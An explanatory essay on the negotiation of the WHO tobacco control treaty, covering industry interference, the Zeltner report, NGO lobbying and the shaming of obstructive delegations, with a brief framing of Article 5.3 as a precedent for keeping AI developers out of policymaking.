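# Civil society in the tobacco treaty negotiations, Article 5.3, and the case for excluding AI developers from policymaking

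## The tobacco treaty and how it was negotiated

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is an international treaty that aims to reduce the supply of tobacco and the demand for it. It covers advertising, health warnings, second-hand smoke and smuggling, among other things. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, negotiated it in Geneva between October 2000 and March 2003. It was the first treaty that states had negotiated under WHO's auspices. By 2023 it had 183 Parties (the states and regional organisations that it binds), according to the page *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* on Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath website about the tobacco industry.

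Two parts of the tobacco treaty's history are relevant outside public health. Health campaigners lobbied the delegations throughout the talks and publicly shamed the states they thought were being obstructive. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, which makes it the obvious precedent for excluding the companies that build advanced AI models from AI policymaking. Both are hard to understand without some knowledge of how the talks worked and what governments had just learnt from the tobacco companies' own files.

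### A treaty in stages, agreed by consensus

A framework convention sets out general duties and creates the institutions to run them. The detail comes later, in separate agreements called protocols, which a Party may join or decline. This lets governments commit to a goal before settling the hardest questions about how to reach it. The tobacco negotiators identified two subjects for protocols, cross-border advertising and illicit trade. According to the chair's report on the talks, which WHO (2003) put before its member states, most governments preferred to leave both until the convention was in force. Drafting protocols at once would have drawn effort away from ratification, and waiting meant that only states that had joined the convention would write them. Tobacco Tactics recounts that consultants to Philip Morris advised the company that later protocols would affect its business more than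 the convention would.

Under consensus, a text passes when no state objects, so a government that would lose a vote can still bargain. WHO's constitution allows two thirds of the member states to adopt a convention over the objections of the rest. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a tobacco treaty without the large tobacco-producing countries would have been much less useful. The drafting method gave reluctant governments more leverage. At the second session, the negotiators merged the chair's draft with the states' proposals to produce the working text. A reluctant government's wording then stayed in the text until somebody persuaded that government to drop it or found a compromise.

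*Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) follows one such government, Japan's, through 96 documents from the talks. Japan's finance ministry had a large interest in the outcome, since the state owned 67% of the cigarette maker Japan Tobacco until March 2002 and 50% by the time the paper was written. The chair's first draft required health warnings to include a pictogram. Japan proposed that warnings "may" include one, and the treaty uses "may". The draft also called for legislative action on liability. Japan wanted that passage deleted, and the final text has Parties "consider" such action. The word "appropriate", a favourite of the Japanese delegation, occurs 62 times in the treaty.

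Assunta and Chapman conclude that Japan seriously weakened the FCTC. Their evidence is mainly that the final text resembles what Japan asked for. They acknowledge that Japan was not alone, since the United States, Germany, Russia, India and China were among the countries that wanted a broad treaty in 2000. Not every clause got weaker. In their own comparison, the wording on advertising went from "strict restrictions" in the first draft to "a comprehensive ban or restrictions" in the final text. An official of Japan's foreign ministry defended the flexible wording to them, arguing that many countries could not have complied with anything firmer and so would never have ratified. Japan ratified in June 2004, among the first 20 countries to do so. The drafting record cannot show whether a stricter treaty with fewer members would have saved more lives.

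### From resolution to treaty

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO's member states, has passed resolutions on tobacco since 1970, none of them legally binding. It took up the idea of an international instrument in 1995 and in 1996 resolved that WHO should develop a framework convention. Little happened until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a physician and former prime minister of Norway, was elected WHO's director-general in 1998. She made the treaty a priority and set May 2003 as the deadline. In May 1999 the Assembly created a working group to prepare draft elements and an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (INB) to negotiate the text.

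| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 October 1999 and 27–29 March 2000 | Working group | Provisional draft elements |
| 12–13 October 2000 | Public hearing | Testimony for the negotiators |
| 16–21 October 2000 | INB-1 | Agreement to start from the draft elements; the chair, Celso Amorim of Brazil, then wrote a first full draft |
| 30 April – 5 May 2001 | INB-2 | Working text combining the chair's draft with states' proposals |
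| 22–28 November 2001 | INB-3 | Revised working texts |
| 18–23 March 2002 | INB-4 | A new chair, Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa of Brazil, and a mandate for him to write a new draft |
| 14–25 October 2002 | INB-5 | Fewer options; informal talks on six disputed issues |
| 17 February – 1 March 2003 | INB-6 | Final text |
| 21 May 2003 | World Health Assembly | Unanimous adoption |
| 27 February 2005 | | Entry into force, after 40 ratifications |

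Sources differ on the day the treaty was adopted. Assunta and Chapman give 23 May, while the Secretariat of the WHO FCTC gives 21 May in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The Secretariat is the better authority because it is the treaty's own office.

The six issues still in dispute at INB-5 were advertising, money for implementation, illicit trade, liability, packaging and labelling, and the relation between trade and health. By the last session only advertising and money still needed informal groups of their own. Governments did much of the work between sessions, in regional meetings where they prepared for the next round. In March 2001, for example, 21 African countries met in Johannesburg, and African states met again before every later session. These meetings must have helped small delegations a good deal. South Africa sent five people to INB-6 and India eight, while Japan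 sent 20.

### What the industry's files contained

In the summer of 1999 Brundtland received an internal report suggesting that tobacco companies had tried to obstruct WHO's work. The evidence came from company documents that US lawsuits had made public. That October she appointed four outside experts to investigate, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's Federal Office of Public Health. They included David Kessler, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. In the first half of 2000, the experts and eight researchers searched company databases and two document depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. They identified over 700 relevant documents and interviewed about a dozen people. The resulting report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities*, known as the Zeltner report, is dated July 2000, three months before the treaty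 talks opened.

Its main evidence is a plan that Philip Morris executives drew up in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. They identified 26 threats to the industry, ranked WHO's tobacco programme first, and proposed to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" it. The company did much of this work through its food subsidiaries, business associations, and front groups, which speak for an industry while appearing independent of it. The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to represent farmers, but Zeltner's committee found that cigarette companies had funded it and directed its work.

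Some of the companies' consultants held positions inside the UN system. Gaston Vettorazzi, a former WHO pesticide official, received nearly US$100,000 over two years from an industry body while advising the UN panel that set safety levels for pesticides used on tobacco, and he did not disclose the money. The panel's scientific conclusions agreed with his, though the committee could not establish that he had brought them about. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer who attacked WHO's priorities in the press, sat on a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas. According to company papers, he billed British American Tobacco (BAT) a monthly fee during part of that time. Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him for his work, and an official of the regional office denied that he had influenced its tobacco policy.

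The chapter on national delegates is the most revealing for a treaty negotiation. Before the Assemblies of 1986, 1988 and 1992, the companies lobbied delegates from developing countries, telling them that tobacco control was a concern for rich countries and would deprive poor countries of a cash crop. In 1992 the Assembly adopted what the industry called the "Malawi Resolution", which led the UN to set up a contact point for the economics of tobacco. The companies celebrated, but the UN closed the contact point before it had achieved much. The committee told WHO to address farmers' loss of tobacco income as a legitimate problem.

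The companies wrote these papers for their own use, which makes the papers strong evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved. Employees and consultants have reason to exaggerate their successes to whoever pays them, and in several cases the committee could not tell whether a tactic had worked. In their campaign against a large study of passive smoking and lung cancer, the companies failed to change the findings but got journalists around the world to report that the study had found no added risk. The papers also largely stop in the mid-1990s and come only from firms involved in American litigation. The committee's conclusion that the companies had caused "significant harm" is therefore an informed judgement, and the committee did not quantify the harm.

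A company spokeswoman told CBS News at the time that her firm did not understand the report's purpose and wanted to end its quarrels with WHO. Thirteen years later, Zeltner maintained that little had changed (Ngo, 2013, *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*).

### Delegates, observers and the public

People could attend the negotiations as delegates, accredited observers or members of the public. Delegates negotiated on behalf of states, and each government alone chose whom to send. Accredited observers represented organisations that WHO had formally admitted. They could follow the meetings and speak when the chair allowed, but could not vote. Members of the public could only watch the sittings that states chose to open.

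Health campaigners attended mainly as observers, which required WHO's recognition. The Assembly had asked the negotiators to consider wider participation by non-governmental organisations (NGOs). On 26 April 2001, four days before INB-2, WHO admitted two more NGOs: the International Non-Governmental Coalition Against Tobacco, and Infact, an American group that campaigns against corporate abuses and had founded one of the two NGO coalitions at the talks. Collin, Lee and Bissell (2002), in *The framework convention on tobacco control*, called civil society's role unusual and saw a tension in widening participation within an organisation built around states.

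Philip Morris had sought WHO accreditation for NGOs friendly to its positions, and some organisations with tobacco funding already had formal standing at WHO. The 2001 BMJ article *WHO says tobacco industry "used" institute to undermine its policies* concerned the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body that had received $40,000 from a Philip Morris vice president in 1993. A WHO official told the journal that the institute's status as an NGO would come into question.

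On 12 and 13 October 2000, just before INB-1, WHO held the first public hearing in its history, where health groups, tobacco companies and farmers' organisations could put their case. It received 514 written submissions, and representatives of 144 organisations testified. WHO gave the record to the negotiators and published it online. Health groups' submissions outnumbered the industry's by four to one, and about 80% of the oral testimony favoured strict controls. On the same two days, a WHO scientific committee met in Geneva, and WHO invited selected companies to inform it about changes to their products. WHO was thus willing to hear information and arguments from the industry, but only states made the decisions.

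Part of the reason was formal, since states negotiate treaties and a tobacco company is neither a state nor an NGO. The other part was that the companies' aims conflicted with tobacco control, an argument that WHO's *Tobacco industry interference with tobacco control* (2008) later put in general terms. Tobacco control succeeds when people quit or never start. A company's managers owe its owners every legal effort to maximise profit, so they can be expected to work against any tobacco control policy that works. This argument does not depend on the misconduct in the Zeltner report, because an industry's record of honesty does not determine whether its aims conflict with a policy.

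The tobacco companies had no seat in the negotiations, but their positions still made it into the text. At the hearing, Japan Tobacco used the word "appropriate" eight times in five minutes and repeatedly appealed to national sovereignty. Assunta and Chapman found that Japan's proposals over the next six sessions closely followed the company's. By INB-6, the Japanese delegation had as many officials from the finance ministry, which had influence over the company's policies, as from the health ministry. This does not prove that Japan Tobacco dictated the proposals, since a state that owns a cigarette company has its own reasons to protect it. But a rule that bars companies does not exclude government delegates who share their interests.

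### The recommendations and resolution WHA54.18

Zeltner's committee made 58 recommendations, most of them about WHO's own conduct. Some dealt with conflicts of interest among staff and advisers, and others with protecting research. In two of them, the committee proposed that member states discuss whether they had adequate ways to disclose their delegates' links to tobacco companies, and whether WHO had adequate ways to find such links among NGOs.

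In April 2001 WHO's secretariat gave the Assembly a short account of progress, WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001). It had introduced a declaration of interests that experts, consultants and advisers must sign before appointment, and it put both questions about disclosure to the member states. Missing from the account are several of the more demanding proposals:

- an independent officer to enforce the ethics rules
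- a two-year ban on former staff contacting WHO on a tobacco company's behalf
- public logs of senior officials' outside contacts on tobacco policy
- an independent review of the pesticide decisions in which Vettorazzi had a part

These are the recommendations that WHO is most likely never to have carried out, but the omission is weak evidence because only nine months had passed. WHO's 2008 summary of the committee's work mentions the 58 recommendations but not how many WHO had carried out. At least one influenced the treaty. The committee had suggested that the FCTC might provide for monitoring of the industry, and under Article 20.4 Parties undertake to cooperate on a global system for collecting information about the industry's activities.

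The member states responded in May 2001 by unanimously adopting resolution WHA54.18. They noted "with great concern" that the industry had set out to subvert the role of governments and of WHO. They urged one another to be aware of any affiliations between the industry and members of their delegations, and urged both governments and WHO to be alert to further subversion. They also called on WHO to keep them informed of what the industry was doing.

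WHA54.18 was a severe public judgment of the tobacco industry, but it required very little of governments. A government could comply by knowing that one of its delegates had ties to a tobacco company, without publishing the fact or sending someone else. The operative paragraphs do not cover NGOs, although the secretariat had also put the question of NGOs to the Assembly. Like every earlier Assembly resolution on tobacco, it had no legal force. A binding duty to protect policy from the industry came only with Article 5.3, which the same governments were still negotiating.

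## How the Framework Convention Alliance lobbied delegations, 2000–2003

Health campaigners had no vote in the negotiations, so they needed governments to propose and defend the provisions they wanted. Two coalitions of NGOs organised most of the campaigning. The Framework Convention Alliance (FCA) lobbied delegations directly and tried to improve the text clause by clause. The Network for Accountability of Tobacco Transnationals (NATT), which Infact had founded, put more of its effort into exposing the tobacco companies and rousing the public against them.

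### From a few health groups to a worldwide coalition

The FCA began in the late 1990s with a handful of health groups, most of them from rich countries. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, both American, were among the founders. By the end of the talks, the FCA had more than 200 member organisations in 93 countries, according to *Controlling Big Tobacco* (Multinational Monitor, 2004) by Anna White, whose group took part in the campaign.

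Laurent Huber, the first director of the Framework Convention Alliance (FCA), recalls in *20 Years of FCTC* that it remained a loose coalition until it incorporated in Switzerland in 2003. ASH ran the secretariat. WHO accredited only organisations, and the FCA was not yet one, so its lobbyists attended under the accreditation of NGOs that WHO already recognised.

Most of the money came from Western countries. WHO and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports UN programmes, also paid for some of the early work. Marten and Smith (2017), in *State Support*, argue that states deliberately funded and directed WHO to help NGOs organise, because NGOs could press other governments in ways that diplomats could not. If that is right, the FCA was partly an instrument of the states that wanted a treaty. But *Beyond idealism and realism*, a study of Canadian NGOs and their government during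 the talks based on documents and 18 interviews, found that the NGOs neither opposed the government nor simply conformed to its wishes.

The FCA decided by consensus. Members argued over a position until everybody could accept it, and then they all gave delegates the same message. During the sessions they met daily to coordinate. Between sessions they consulted one another through a closed web link, and each organisation lobbied its own government by whatever means worked in that country. Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*, regard this ability to present a single position as the coalition's most important achievement. But relying on consensus also meant that the coalition could press hard only where its members agreed, and they disagreed about the relation between trade and health.

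NATT had more than 75 member groups in 50 countries, and many of these groups also belonged to the FCA. Its members collected examples of companies trying to influence governments' positions, then used them in lobbying and in the press. For instance, the Zambia Consumer Association discovered that the industry had lobbied Zambian delegates in Geneva by telephone, and Infact published the case in a 2003 report, *Treaty Trespassers*. Before several sessions, NATT also organised "International Weeks of Resistance", with demonstrations at the premises of Philip Morris and BAT.

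### Lobbying the delegations

FCA members began by submitting amendments that set their preferred wording beside the chair's draft. An NGO's amendment had no effect until a government took it up, after which it was as hard to remove as Japan's proposals.

Ammann's *Lobbying, civil society organizations, and the international law of tobacco control* (2024) quotes a list of the FCA's other methods from a 2009 study by Hadii Mamudu and Stanton Glantz. The list includes briefings, expert help for delegates (particularly those from developing countries), position papers and face-to-face meetings in the corridors. The NGOs also invited delegates to lunchtime seminars with tobacco control specialists, lobbied during the breaks and met officials in their home countries.

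Every morning of a session, the FCA handed out its newsletter, the *Alliance Bulletin*. The *Bulletin* explained the issues under negotiation, recommended policies that had worked elsewhere, exposed industry tactics and reported what each government was arguing for. Its back page announced the FCA's awards for the most and least helpful delegations. The reporting probably helped delegations of one or two people, who could not follow several meetings at once but could read the next morning what had happened in the ones they missed. Governments could also no longer count on defending unpopular positions unnoticed.

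It was harder to get into the rooms where delegates did the drafting. Much of the bargaining took place in working groups and informal meetings, which the NGOs had to fight to enter. At INB-6, campaigners were still lining up outside the room where delegates were settling the final draft. The NGOs therefore needed friendly delegates for information as well as for votes of support.

Small delegations needed the NGOs' help. Many countries sent health officials without a lawyer. Geneva Health Files, a newsletter on global health, lists the inexperience of WHO and the health delegates in treaty-making among the obstacles facing supporters of a strong convention. FCA members offered technical and legal advice. ASH also helped tobacco control experts from low-income countries attend the talks, including some who represented governments it wanted to influence.

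### Allies in the South

According to Huber, the FCA's allies were India, Thailand, Canada, New Zealand, the island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean, and the whole of Africa. Few of these countries could match the United States or Japan in staff or economic power, but there were many of them, and a chair who needs consensus cannot easily ignore a large bloc that refuses a weak clause.

Akinbode Oluwafemi, a Nigerian campaigner on NATT's steering committee, told Multinational Monitor that special briefings for African delegates had strengthened the region's support after some initial resistance. Muyunda Ililonga of the Zambia Consumer Association said the delegates changed their minds because they had come to believe that tobacco was not benefiting their economies, while the companies increasingly looked to Africa for future customers. Both were describing their own side's success.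 African governments were also holding regional meetings before the sessions, so the campaigners were briefing delegations already used to working together.

Campaigners formed the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance in 2001. The Thai delegate Hatai Chitanondh worked closely with the NGOs and later recalled that colleagues from other developing countries had urged Thailand to hold firm, because developing countries outnumbered the United States, Japan and their allies. The Pacific state of Palau pressed for the protection against industry influence that became Article 5.3.

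This support was especially damaging to the tobacco companies, which had been telling governments that tobacco control was a preoccupation of the rich world.

### What the companies told the same delegations

In *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012) identified eight arguments in the companies' campaign against the treaty, including the rich-world argument. They reviewed over 4,500 internal industry documents and analysed the 1,366 they judged relevant. They also used official papers, 45 issues of the FCA's Bulletin and a review of earlier research.

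The companies warned that the treaty would deprive farmers and workers of their livelihoods, conflict with trade agreements and set a precedent for regulating other industries. They also claimed that WHO had no mandate for such a treaty, was infringing national sovereignty and had failed to consult the industry as good governance required. They offered voluntary measures as an alternative to binding rules. BAT continued to question WHO's mandate even though its own lawyers, in two analyses it had commissioned, acknowledged that WHO was competent to negotiate a tobacco treaty.

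Consultants to Philip Morris sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states, and states that might veto or weaken the treaty. The companies then concentrated on governments they thought they could persuade. Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia seem to have become their most useful allies. The companies also encouraged ministries of trade, justice and economic affairs to get involved, hoping to set them against the health ministry. BAT considered this approach successful in Britain.

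Tobacco companies also recruited others to speak for them. Japan Tobacco commissioned the British philosopher Roger Scruton to attack international bureaucracy, and the FCTC in particular. A BAT manager wrote in 1999 that the International Tobacco Growers' Association should work for the company "at extreme arms length", with BAT in the "driver's seat". Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the treaty while looking for third parties to oppose it more aggressively.

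These efforts seem to have achieved less than the companies hoped. Weishaar and colleagues found some signs that they had stirred up conflict between delegations, but no evidence that voluntary programmes had made a substantive difference to the negotiations or that attempts to slow the talks had been particularly successful. They acknowledge that the industry's arguments may not have substantially undermined the treaty. However, relatively few company papers from the negotiating years are available, and most of those they cite came from BAT. Company files are also a poor guide to what governments, including Japan's, did for their own reasons.

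### The advertising ban

The campaigners got most of what they wanted on advertising. The industry's allies had begun arguing against a ban before the first session. In submissions to the public hearing of October 2000, the International Advertising Association and a German advertising foundation argued that a comprehensive ban would violate freedom of speech. The Advertising Council of Russia predicted economic damage in a submission that BAT's Russian company had prepared.

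The chair's first draft called only for "strict restrictions" on advertising, but from INB-2 supporters of a complete ban could add their own wording beside it. Governments still disagreed about advertising when they met for INB-5.

The European Union was a particular problem for the campaigners because its members negotiated from a common position, so a reluctant government could hold back the others. According to Weishaar and colleagues, Germany reportedly used its influence in Europe and Latin America to weaken the treaty. At a side meeting during INB-2, Huber asked European delegates to support an article on second-hand smoke. An Irish delegate replied vehemently that this was not feasible because it might violate a right to smoke. Ireland broke with the common European position at INB-5 and later became the first country to ban smoking comprehensively in public places.

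Advertising was still in dispute after Ireland's break, and at INB-6 it was one of only two subjects that needed an informal group. The compromise, Article 13, requires Parties to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or to restrict them if they consider a ban contrary to their own constitution, as the United States does. This is a better compromise than adding a word like "appropriate", because it deals with a specific legal objection without lowering the standard for every other Party.

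*Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Lee, Chagas and Novotny, 2010) quotes a statement from the NGO side about the final round. According to the statement, developing countries made the treaty stronger by resisting efforts by the United States, Germany and Japan to weaken it, and also championed the NGOs' positions. Campaigners usually have reason to claim a victory for themselves, so the credit they gave these governments deserves some weight.

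### The defeat on trade

Many campaigners wanted a clause that would give health priority whenever tobacco control conflicted with a trade agreement, but they did not get it. A government could have relied on such a clause if, for example, another country challenged its health warnings at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Hatai Chitanondh, the Thai delegate, proposed wording of this kind from INB-2 onwards, and by his account the US delegate strongly opposed it each time.

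The companies had prepared for this fight early. BAT hired a public affairs firm to write short briefing papers for ministers and officials, which would claim that WHO's provisions "contravene articles X, Y and Z of the WTO". X, Y and Z were placeholders, so BAT had apparently settled on the conclusion before anybody had identified the articles. In 2002 the WTO and WHO concluded in a joint report that none of the treaty proposals was inherently inconsistent with WTO rules. Russia and Turkey still rejected giving the FCTC precedence.

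*International Trade Versus Public Health During the FCTC Negotiations, 1999-2003* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2011) compared interviews with participants against negotiating papers and industry documents. It found that even some governments that generally favoured strong tobacco control opposed the clause. They feared that others would use health as a pretext for protecting their own producers, and that the clause would set a precedent for escaping obligations under existing treaties. Since neither side could build a consensus, the negotiators dropped any explicit provision on trade. Some health advocates accepted this because they believed that health would prevail in future disputes anyway.

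Hatai Chitanondh recalled that after NGOs protested outside the negotiating room at INB-6, the US delegates stopped rebutting Thailand's proposals and left that to a small group of other tobacco-friendly countries. By this first-hand account, NGO pressure changed how a powerful delegation behaved. It did not change the result, because decisions required consensus and other countries took over the objections.

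Only a line in the preamble remains, in which the Parties declare themselves "determined to give priority to their right to protect public health". A preamble can guide how a treaty is interpreted but does not impose a separate duty. Events so far have given some support to the advocates who expected health to prevail. Tobacco companies used international trade agreements to challenge plain packaging laws, and Marten and Smith note that the governments won, contrary to what many in global health had predicted. Still, the governments had to fight those cases, and an explicit clause might have discouraged the companies from bringing them.

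### Gregory Jacob's criticism

Gregory Jacob, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, helped negotiate the treaty between 2001 and 2003 and published a critique of the process in 2004. In *Administering the Mark of Cain*, Jacob (2018) argued that later events had borne out his critique. He sympathised with the NGOs' cause, however, thought the finished treaty beneficial, and called much of their information valuable and accurate.

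Jacob was troubled that delegations without lawyers were getting their only free legal advice from organisations campaigning for a particular result. He wrote that the NGOs "did not act as disinterested legal advisors" and that more than one delegation was "hoodwinked" by distorted versions of the truth. He also thought that health officials were using the talks to get around their own governments. Many had failed to win strong tobacco laws at home, and some said from the floor that they wanted strict wording in the treaty to force their governments to act.

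Campaigners describe the same legal help as a public service. Shane Bradbrook, a New Zealand campaigner on the FCA's steering committee, told Multinational Monitor that delegations were eager for credible information and for support in developing strong health positions. So the two sides agree that small delegations leaned heavily on the NGOs, and what they disagree about is the quality of the advice. Even honest advocates tend to leave out points that hurt their case, and a health official with no legal training would have had trouble noticing. On this Jacob seems to me[...]

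## Public shaming of Japan, Germany and the United States

Legal advice and morning briefings helped governments that already wanted a strong treaty. Campaigners had much less to offer a government that wanted a weak one, so they tried to make its position embarrassing.

### The awards, the clock and the "axis of evil"

The FCA's best-known tool was the awards in the *Alliance Bulletin*. It gave helpful delegations an Orchid and obstructive ones a Dirty Ashtray, with a short reason for each. Organisations could also receive awards. Daud Malik recalls in an opinion column for the Pakistani outlet Technology Times that the UN and WHO shared a Dirty Ashtray on 21 February 2003 for "forcing us to breathe smoky air while debating a tobacco control treaty".

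Malik, who dislikes WHO's policy on e-cigarettes, complains that a country could earn a Dirty Ashtray merely for disagreeing with the campaigners. He has a point, since the FCA both accused countries and judged them. But some of its reasons were better than others. In May 2001 the FCA gave the United States the award for its interventions on particular provisions, which anyone in the room could check. In 2008 it gave Japan the award for "a pattern of behaviour" aimed at undermining a protocol, which is a claim about motive and much harder to verify.

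NATT had its own Marlboro Man award, named after the cowboy in Philip Morris's advertisements, for governments that it thought were serving the tobacco companies. Accusing a government of serving the companies was more serious than accusing it of obstruction, because a government can weaken a treaty text for its own reasons.

Campaigners also set up a "death clock", which showed a running total of the people tobacco had killed since work on the treaty began. Just before the last session, Brundtland put the toll at 4.9 million a year (Capdevila 2003, *Big Tobacco, Powerful Nations Derailing Treaty*). At that rate, a clock would advance by about 13,400 a day, or about 174,000 over the 13 days of INB-6. By linking delay to deaths, the clock put the most pressure on whichever governments were causing the delay, though it named none of them.

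The harshest label came at INB-4 in March 2002, when an NGO called Japan part of an "axis of evil", a phrase President George W. Bush had used two months earlier for Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The NGO almost certainly meant Germany and the United States as the other members, since critics usually named them alongside Japan.

Academics joined the criticism. In *The world's first international tobacco control treaty*, published in the BMJ, Gilmore and Collin (2002) wrote that a few states with large tobacco companies were holding out for a weaker treaty. The table gives examples of public criticism from the negotiating years.

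| Date | Target | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| INB-2, May 2001 | United States | Dirty Ashtray for trying to weaken provisions on tax and price, "light" and "low" brand names, and packaging and labelling |
| INB-4, March 2002 | Japan | Part of an "axis of evil" |
| October 2002, the month of INB-5 | United States, Japan and Germany | Obstructing a strong treaty, according to Gilmore and Collin |
| February 2003, just before INB-6 | Germany, Japan and the United States | Trying to block progress on the draft, according to health and consumer groups |
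| INB-6, 21 February 2003 | UN and WHO | Dirty Ashtray for the smoky air at the talks |

### How shaming might change a government's position

What a delegate does in Geneva is normally invisible to the people who could hold the government accountable for it. Campaigners used the Dirty Ashtray awards to publicize it. Delegates who won one knew that every other delegation had read about it in the *Alliance Bulletin*. This was uncomfortable, but delegates mostly work from instructions written in their capitals, so discomfort alone seldom changes a position. Campaigners therefore also took the criticism to journalists and sympathetic members of parliament at home, who could ask ministers why the country was siding with cigarette companies. If ministers found the questions awkward enough, or if the health ministry could use them in an argument with the finance ministry, the delegation might receive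 new instructions.

Public shaming can fail if the press has no interest in a treaty negotiation, or if ministers care more about tobacco revenue than about what foreign campaigners think of them. A delegation that feels insulted may also stop talking to the NGOs, which depended on delegates for news from the closed meetings.

Shaming can be useful even when the target does not change its position. A government that has to defend itself every morning is a less attractive ally, and small delegations that might have followed its lead are warned that they could be shamed too.

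The best evidence that shaming worked would be that a government changed its position soon after being criticized, its officials attributed the change to the criticism, and no other explanation fit as well. The evidence for Japan, Germany and the United States falls short of this in each case, though in different ways.

### Japan: the proposals

Japan received more Dirty Ashtrays during the negotiations than any other country. Japan is also the best-documented case, because Assunta and Chapman combined the negotiating papers with interviews. They sorted Japan's proposals by subject and looked for recurring words that make a duty optional, such as "appropriate", "may", "latitude" and "flexibility". They then compared the proposals with Japan Tobacco's statement at the public hearing and with the final treaty.

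Assunta also interviewed nine people: four current or former Japanese officials, a member of parliament, three people from NGOs, and Derek Yach, the former head of WHO's tobacco programme. The finance ministry declined an interview and never sent the written answers it had agreed to provide. The paper discloses that Assunta chaired the FCA when it was published. The main study of whether the FCA's shaming affected Japan is therefore partly the FCA's own work, though its documents come from WHO.

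At INB-1, Japan proposed that states should have "a certain degree of latitude" in choosing their measures, and that administrative measures should count as well as laws. It sent seven people to each of the first two sessions, mainly from the health ministry and none from the finance ministry. The delegation then grew to 10, 13, 18 and finally 20. This growth alone is weak evidence that tobacco interests had gained influence within the delegation, since the American delegation also grew, from 9 to 17, and Russia had 26 people at INB-4. The later addition of finance ministry officials is better evidence of that influence.

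The comparison with Japan Tobacco looks like this:

| Subject | Chair's first draft | Japan Tobacco | Japanese government | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" and "mild" on packs | Ban the terms | No ban | "Appropriate measures" so that the terms do not suggest less harm | No misleading labels, which "may include" these terms |
| Advertising | Strict restrictions | No total ban | "Appropriate restrictions" | A comprehensive ban, or restrictions |
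| Vending machines | None where minors can reach them | No ban | Strict limits on minors' access, as domestic law determines | No access for minors; a total ban is optional |
| Money for poorer countries | A voluntary funding mechanism | No position listed | Delete the text | Promote existing funding channels, "as appropriate" |

The government's proposals are close to the company's on the first three subjects, though usually a little softer. But Assunta and Chapman list no request from Japan Tobacco that matches the government's proposed deletions on money and liability, so the company's wishes cannot fully explain the government's proposals. Yach told Assunta that Japan uses similar language about food, medicines and marketing because it generally dislikes rules that force businesses to change. If he is right, the government and the company may have sounded alike partly because they shared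 a regulatory tradition.

Over the six sessions, Japan used "appropriate" at least 34 times in its proposals and asked for deletions at least 35 times. The final treaty uses "appropriate" 62 times, and it uses "may" 27 times across 16 articles. These counts are suggestive but a crude measure of weakness. Assunta and Chapman do not compare them with other treaties, which are full of such words. Some uses of "may" also do no harm. The clause on vending machines, for example, provides that Parties may commit to a total ban, which adds an option on top of a duty.

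Other governments also blocked some of Japan's proposed wording. At INB-3, Japan wanted to limit obligations on prices and on sales to minors with the phrase "within the means at its disposal and its capabilities". At the next session, the African states objected that the reference to capabilities could become a loophole, and the South-East Asian states called it redundant.

### Japan: shame or a cheap treaty?

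Assunta and Chapman say that the "axis of evil" label affected Japan's negotiating stance. Their evidence is a former health ministry official's recollection that the Japanese were "shocked to be blamed and to be framed as such". A group of anti-smoking parliamentarians also found the label useful as a slogan that gave them "political leverage". As the theory predicts, criticism from Geneva entered domestic politics.

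However, the dates of Japan's proposals do not fit a change of stance. Governments had until 15 May 2002, two months after INB-4, to submit wording for the chair's new text. In this round Japan submitted its wording on pictograms and proposed that states should "appropriately restrict" advertising. It also proposed that limits on sponsorship should apply only to tobacco brands, which would have let companies sponsor events under their corporate names. At INB-6, almost a year after the label, Japan asked to delete the passages on liability and funding. The officials may well have been shocked, but they kept asking for a weaker treaty. The testimony also comes from the health ministry, the part of the government most likely to welcome outside pressure, while the finance ministry gave no account.

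Shaming more plausibly influenced Japan's later decision to join the treaty. Japan signed on 9 March 2004 and ratified on 8 June, which Yach called an "extraordinary turn around". A foreign ministry official told Assunta that media interest and public support for ratification had been "much bigger than I really expected". Japanese and foreign newspapers had been criticising the government's position for years.

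But by then ratification required very little of Japan. An official in the foreign ministry's treaty bureau wrote unofficially that "no implementing of legislation or budgetary action is necessary". The main visible change was to the health warnings, which had to cover at least 30% of the front of the pack by mid-2005. Japan chose text-only warnings, as the treaty allowed.

The treaty's weak text made it easy for Japan to ratify, but that does not fully explain why Japan did so early, since governments can leave even an easy treaty unratified for years. Public criticism is one possible reason. Another, which was Yach's explanation, is that Japan wanted to be seen as a reliable supporter of the UN at a time when the United States was not. A third is that Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister just before INB-2, had supported tobacco control as health minister. Most plausibly, some mixture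 of these pressures made ratification attractive. Shaming probably helped to get Japan into the treaty, but there is no good sign that it led Japan to accept a stronger text.

Japan's later conduct supports this reading. In *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) and Japanese anti-tobacco measures* (2008), Satomura, Iwanaga and colleagues judged that Japan was trying to follow the treaty but that its measures were insufficient and seemed to have little effect on smoking rates. Japan also still had the Tobacco Business Law of 1984, under which the state is supposed to promote the sound growth of the tobacco industry. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* (2010), this law prevented Japan from declaring it a goal of its national health programme to reduce smoking, even after it ratified the treaty.

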